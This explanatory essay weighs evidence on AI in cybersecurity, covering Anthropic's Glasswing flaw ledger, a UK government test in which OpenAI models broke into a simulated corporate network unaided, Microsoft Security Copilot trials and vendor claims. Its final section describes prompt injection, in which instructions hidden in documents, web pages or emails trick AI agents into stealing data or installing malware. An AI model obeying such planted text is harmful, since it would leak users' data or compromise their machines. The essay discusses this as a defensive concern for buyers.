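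Other critics doubted that Mythos was special. profserious described a test in which all eight models found the flagship flaw, but cautioned that reliably breaking into a well-defended system is a different ability. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was not better than other models at finding flaws. If these critics were right, Anthropic had oversold its model, but the danger was also greater, since attackers could find flaws with models that nobody was withholding.

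Schneier also complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. The company had already begun to address this on May 22, when it published a ledger of its findings that lists each undisclosed flaw only as a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered the finding since the hash was published. The hash cannot prove when Claude found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records.

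The record of AI-found flaws has grown quickly. In April, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could attribute only one CVE number to Project Glasswing, CSO reported. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that maintainers had patched 97 flaws. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws and 230 CVE records, many listed publicly with the name of the affected program. Beaumont now had much of the kind of evidence he had asked for in February.

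The November figures also partly show how common false alarms are. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. But Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review. The confirmed flaws also include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix.

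Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger about five months into the project and found that it marked 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's summary gave 421 as patched. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it also has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat its count.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This is a reason for caution about the February announcement, which relied heavily on the term "high-severity". Garrity still described AI tools as "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

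Some of the flaws clearly pass Beaumont's test of importance. One in wolfSSL, a library that programs use for secure connections, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a service's identity. Another, in the FreeBSD operating system, let an attacker run code remotely without logging in, which is far worse than a crash. A few serious flaws don't prove that thousands of others matter, but his suggestion that the project had produced little of consequence no longer holds.

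### A test without a product to sell

Beaumont's argument about incentives applies much less to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, than to Google and Anthropic, which both profit when people take AI seriously. On December 1, 2026, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether OpenAI's models could, without human help, break into a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy.

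Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. They designed it with the NCSC, followed good security practice and did not plant a way in. Many hacking exercises contain a deliberate flaw, so their designers know that a solution exists. Here the models had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

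EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the network was not easy. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

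The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the test was of whether good design alone could keep an attacker out. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, but the test did not measure how often that would happen.

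But many companies have nobody watching closely. Hutchins says many take days to respond to an alarm. An attacker could easily have five undisturbed hours at such a company.

This result challenges Beaumont's position more than anything Google or Anthropic announced. Zero Energy's designers had taken seriously the kind of advice he gives, and the models still got in. Most real networks are weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Patching and strong login checks remain necessary, but a company that may face such a model also needs people who can spot an intruder within hours and backups that the intruder cannot reach.

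## Claims made for AI security products

Security vendors promise that AI will help defenders find intruders in time. Microsoft's Security Copilot is a good test of that promise because Microsoft has run randomised trials of it. Beaumont distrusts AI security products in general, but there is no reliable record of him assessing Security Copilot or the AI slogans at the RSA, Black Hat and Infosecurity Europe trade shows.

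### What Security Copilot does

Security Copilot is a language-model assistant for people who use Microsoft's security software. Microsoft first aimed it at the analysts in security operations centres. One attack can set off dozens of alerts on different machines, and an analyst has to work out how they fit together. Copilot can summarise the incident from these alerts, explain what an attacker's script does, draft a report and suggest a response, such as disconnecting a computer or disabling an account.

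Microsoft Security Copilot runs on its own website or inside other Microsoft products, according to Virtualization Review's *Microsoft Security Copilot Agents* (2025). Plugins for the relevant products process the analyst's question before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the analyst.

Microsoft has since added agents that do routine jobs without being prompted. One sorts suspicious emails, and another looks for gaps in the rules about who may log in and from where. Microsoft's sales brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* advertises more than 40 agents from the company and its partners. It also announces that E5, a Microsoft 365 licence for large organisations, now includes Security Copilot. Microsoft's *Security Copilot* web page offers workshops to help customers start using the agents.

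Because the product is included in the bundle, many CISOs no longer have to decide whether it is worth buying separately, but it may still cost them more later. *Security Copilot* (Miller, 2024), an analyst report updated in July 2026, describes the licensing as independent of Microsoft 365 and warns that heavy use can be expensive. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's announcement, unless E5 covers a limited amount of use and customers pay for the rest.

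### The trial of January 2024

Microsoft's best-known evidence is now almost three years old. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 147 security professionals, most with at least five years' experience, and 149 novices. Everyone worked in a copy of Microsoft's Defender software that contained two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster had taken over a mailbox. A random half of each group also had Copilot.

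The participants wrote a summary of an incident and answered multiple-choice questions in three other tasks. The table compares those who had Copilot with those who didn't.

| Task | Professionals: quality | Professionals: time | Novices: quality | Novices: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an incident | 49% more key facts | 46.2% less | 80% more key facts | 28.5% less (uncertain) |
| Explaining scripts | 12% more accurate | 10.1% less (uncertain) | 34% more accurate | 22.0% less |
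| Incident report | No clear difference | 20.5% less | 25% more accurate | 16.7% less |
| Choosing a response | No clear difference | 26.3% more | 43% more accurate | 19.2% less (uncertain) |

"Uncertain" marks time differences that did not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The times are partly estimates, because Copilot users tended to give better answers and the researchers calculated how long the other group would have needed to do equally good work. Overall, professionals saved about 23% of their time and novices about 26%.

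The researchers assigned Copilot at random, so it is reasonable to credit the tool with these gains, at least on these tasks. But professionals using Copilot were slower at choosing a response, the task closest to stopping an attack. Microsoft says this is because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. That is plausible, and faster software would fix the delay. But even with the extra time, the professionals' answers were hardly any better.

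The largest gains were in the written summaries, but these are also the hardest to interpret. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's understanding. A language model then marked each summary by checking which of 15 key facts it contained. The researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would have scored the same for content as one with only the seven correct facts. This matters because language models are known to invent facts.

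Without Copilot, novices included more key facts on average (5.9) than professionals did (4.7). Experienced analysts may write more briefly, or the two rounds of the trial may have differed. Either way, the number of facts is a poor measure of expertise.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched the tasks closely to what Copilot can do, and that real work would match it less well. They also noted that the professionals had to work without their usual tools, so the trial did not compare Copilot with the way they normally work.

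Almost all the participants wanted to use Copilot again, but that is weak evidence that it worked. Novices thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, while the group without it took only about five minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, so the measured gap was smaller than the real one. Even so, a CISO who asks staff how much time a new AI tool saves may get a large overestimate.

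### Newer numbers

Most of the newer figures in Microsoft's brochure also come from studies that Microsoft ran itself.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Analysts identify malicious emails up to 550% faster | Microsoft's randomised trial of its phishing agent, October 2025 |
| Administrators are up to 204% more accurate at spotting missing login policies | Microsoft's randomised trial of another agent, October 2025 |
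| Teams resolve incidents in 30% less time three months after adopting Copilot | Microsoft's study of live operations, November 2024 |
| Incidents are 68.44% less likely to be reopened | Microsoft's study of live operations, March 2025 |
| Exposure to breach-related costs falls by up to 75% | Forrester's financial model, commissioned by Microsoft, June 2025 |

The 550% figure presumably means that analysts found malicious emails at up to 6.5 times the usual rate, since nobody can save more than 100% of the time a job takes. The meaning of the 204% figure depends on how well people did without the agent, which the brochure leaves out. An improvement of 204% could take an administrator from finding one missing policy in ten to finding three, or from three to nine. "Up to" means that these are the best results, not typical ones.

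The live-operations studies measure real work, but companies choose when to adopt Copilot, and a company investing in new tools may also be hiring analysts or improving its procedures. The figure for reopened incidents is ambiguous too. Analysts may reopen fewer cases because they solved them properly, or because a confidently worded summary gave them no reason to look again.

Only the 75% figure is about the cost of breaches, and it is the weakest of the five. The consultancy Forrester interviewed customers and used what they reported to model a fictional retailer with 10,000 employees. Its study covered Microsoft Defender as a whole, so the figure doesn't isolate Security Copilot's contribution.

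### Faster analysts and fewer breaches

None of these studies measured whether organisations with Copilot suffer fewer breaches. In the 2024 trial, the attack had already happened and the participants knew there was something to investigate. To show that Copilot prevents breaches, researchers would have to run an expensive trial, giving it to a random half of a large number of organisations and following all of them for a long time, because serious breaches are rare at any one organisation.

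No trial described here compares the value of Copilot with that of foundational security, which Beaumont wants organisations to spend on first. Microsoft tested Copilot against no Copilot. If an analyst spends two hours a day on work like that in Microsoft's trial, a 23% time saving is about 28 minutes. That could be well worth having, but the analyst's employer might gain more by paying someone to replace an old mail server or test the backups.

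The better argument for such tools is that incident responders had so much work in October 2026 that they were turning victims away. A tool that helps the same staff handle more cases is useful even if it never stops a break-in by itself. This argument depends on the tools saving time, which Microsoft's trials measured.

Microsoft also promises to help with the shortage of skilled staff by making novices perform more like experts. The trial partly supports this, since novices gained far more accuracy than professionals did. In a post from early 2024, Beaumont imagined a company that lays off IT staff to save money with AI and automation. The remaining staff no longer understand the systems, and they deploy an automation that breaks a critical business process. A novice with a good assistant can answer questions about a script, but may not know which server is critical to the business.

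### CrowdStrike's first recommendation

Beaumont's most specific complaint about product marketing is that CrowdStrike recommended its own agentic AI in a threat report without evidence that attackers' use of AI made it necessary. The wording he quoted matches CrowdStrike's *2025 European Threat Landscape Report* (2025). The first of its six recommendations is to "Adopt agentic AI to scale security operations", on the grounds that attackers are adopting AI "to strike faster, scale operations and evade detection".

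Beaumont was largely right about the evidence. CrowdStrike's 46-page report has almost nothing on attackers' use of AI. It mentions that APT28 (CrowdStrike's "Fancy Bear") used open-source language models in its campaigns, and it predicts in one sentence that AI's popularity will help criminal techniques evolve. The threats it documents in detail are more familiar. CrowdStrike counted nearly 1,000 incidents worldwide involving fraudulent phone calls, and more than 1,000 at European customers involving fake "prove you are human" pages that trick people into running malicious code. It also found 260 criminal brokers advertising access to more than 1,400 European organisations.

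His complaint needs some qualification. CrowdStrike sells agentic AI, but it doesn't name an agentic product in that recommendation. Its second reason for the recommendation is that security teams have too many alerts and too few skilled people, which would be true even if no attacker used AI. Further down, it recommends phishing-resistant login checks, regular account reviews, and patching. Beaumont would agree with all of these, but a hurried reader sees the AI recommendation first.

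CrowdStrike's publicity was less precise than its report. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that groups like Scattered Spider were deploying ransomware 48% faster, "with the average attack now taking just 24 hours". In the report, 35.5 hours is Scattered Spider's average for 2024, but 24 hours is the time for one incident in mid-2025, so the 48% compares a year's average with a single case. CrowdStrike did not attribute the change to AI, and Scattered Spider is known for phoning help desks and persuading staff to give it access.

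Four days later, Underhill (2025) wrote in *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Accelerate Ransomware Attacks Across Europe*, on the trade site eSecurity Planet, that the report "reveals how AI is accelerating ransomware attacks". Beaumont worries about this sort of headline, and in this case the journalist added most of the exaggeration.

CrowdStrike (2026) made the argument more directly the following year, when it announced its 2026 threat hunting report. It quoted Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, as saying that AI "is now embedded in modern adversary operations" and that defenders should use it too. One of the company's examples is a gang that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Few human teams could react that quickly, so the case for some automatic response is strong whether or not the gang used AI.

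The evidence for CrowdStrike's own agents is harder to judge. The company's *2026 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2026) advertises that "AI agent-triggered detection leads" occur at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones. This could mean that CrowdStrike's agents find more suspicious activity than its staff do, or that AI agents on customers' machines set off more alarms than people do. In both cases, more leads can mean more false alarms, since a lead is only something to investigate.

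Microsoft uses the same sales argument. In its brochure, the company promises protection "at machine speed" and concludes that AI is now "a necessity for modern defense" because attackers use generative AI to automate attacks "at unprecedented scale". The brochure has footnotes for its product statistics but none for this claim about attackers.

### AI on the show floor

Security Boulevard's *RSA 2026* (2026) describes some vendors at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in spring 2026 as having "spray painted an AI" onto marketing material from 2021, or added the word "agents" to descriptions of firewalls and antivirus products. It also found vendors quietly using AI for useful security work. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) lists the "agentic SOC", a security operations centre in which AI agents do much of the analysts' work, among the dominant messages on the booths.

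AI marketing was more mixed at Black Hat in Las Vegas that August, where the security executive Andy Ellis surveyed the booths. Schneier on Security's *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (2026) quotes his findings. Nearly half the booths did not mention AI or agents in their taglines, but in some fields, such as identity and application security, almost every vendor led with AI. Ellis was more frustrated that so many tools only tell customers how bad things are.

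A reader commenting on that post added to Beaumont's argument about incentives, saying that a long list of alarming findings, many of them false, also helps a CISO persuade the rest of the company that security needs a bigger budget. If so, some CISOs go along with the exaggeration willingly, not only out of fear. The commenter suggested checking whether a product lets other technical teams report false alarms, because a vendor that wants accurate warnings would need to know about them.

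Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) found that AI and large marketing budgets had drawn attention away from practical risks, such as those involving industrial equipment, browsers and phones. Beaumont made a similar complaint about technology companies in general in an autumn 2024 post. He joked that anyone could beat a major vendor by making the same product without AI, because the big companies had "completely lost focus on their core products and real customer needs".

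But some people who talk about AI at these events have nothing to sell. At Infosecurity Europe 2026, Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, said he had become less sceptical over the past year about AI's importance for security, according to Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

### The Windows agent warning

AI agents also give attackers a new target. In November 2025, Microsoft was testing agents that could open files and use programs on a Windows computer. It warned that attackers could trick an agent into stealing data or installing malware by hiding instructions in a document or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Microsoft left the feature off by default and advised people to turn it on only if they understood the risks.

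Beaumont compared this with Microsoft's old approach to macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. For years, Office warned people that macros could be dangerous but gave them a button to run the macros anyway. Criminals wrote documents that told the reader to press the button. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default, in effect accepting that warnings had not been enough.

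The comparison is good because most people cannot judge a risk that depends on how a language model will treat a hidden sentence. It is a little unfair to Microsoft, which was open about the danger and initially had the feature switched off. But agents are worse than macros in one respect, because a running agent may encounter the hidden instructions on its own, whereas a macro usually needed someone to click.

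The same problem affects AI security products, because they have to process text that attackers write. A phishing agent has to open hostile emails, and FruitShell's developers were already trying to mislead such products. Security Copilot screens users' prompts and the model's answers, according to Virtualization Review, but hostile instructions can also arrive in an email or script that the user asks it to examine. Buyers should therefore ask how often attackers can fool the product, as well as how much time it saves.
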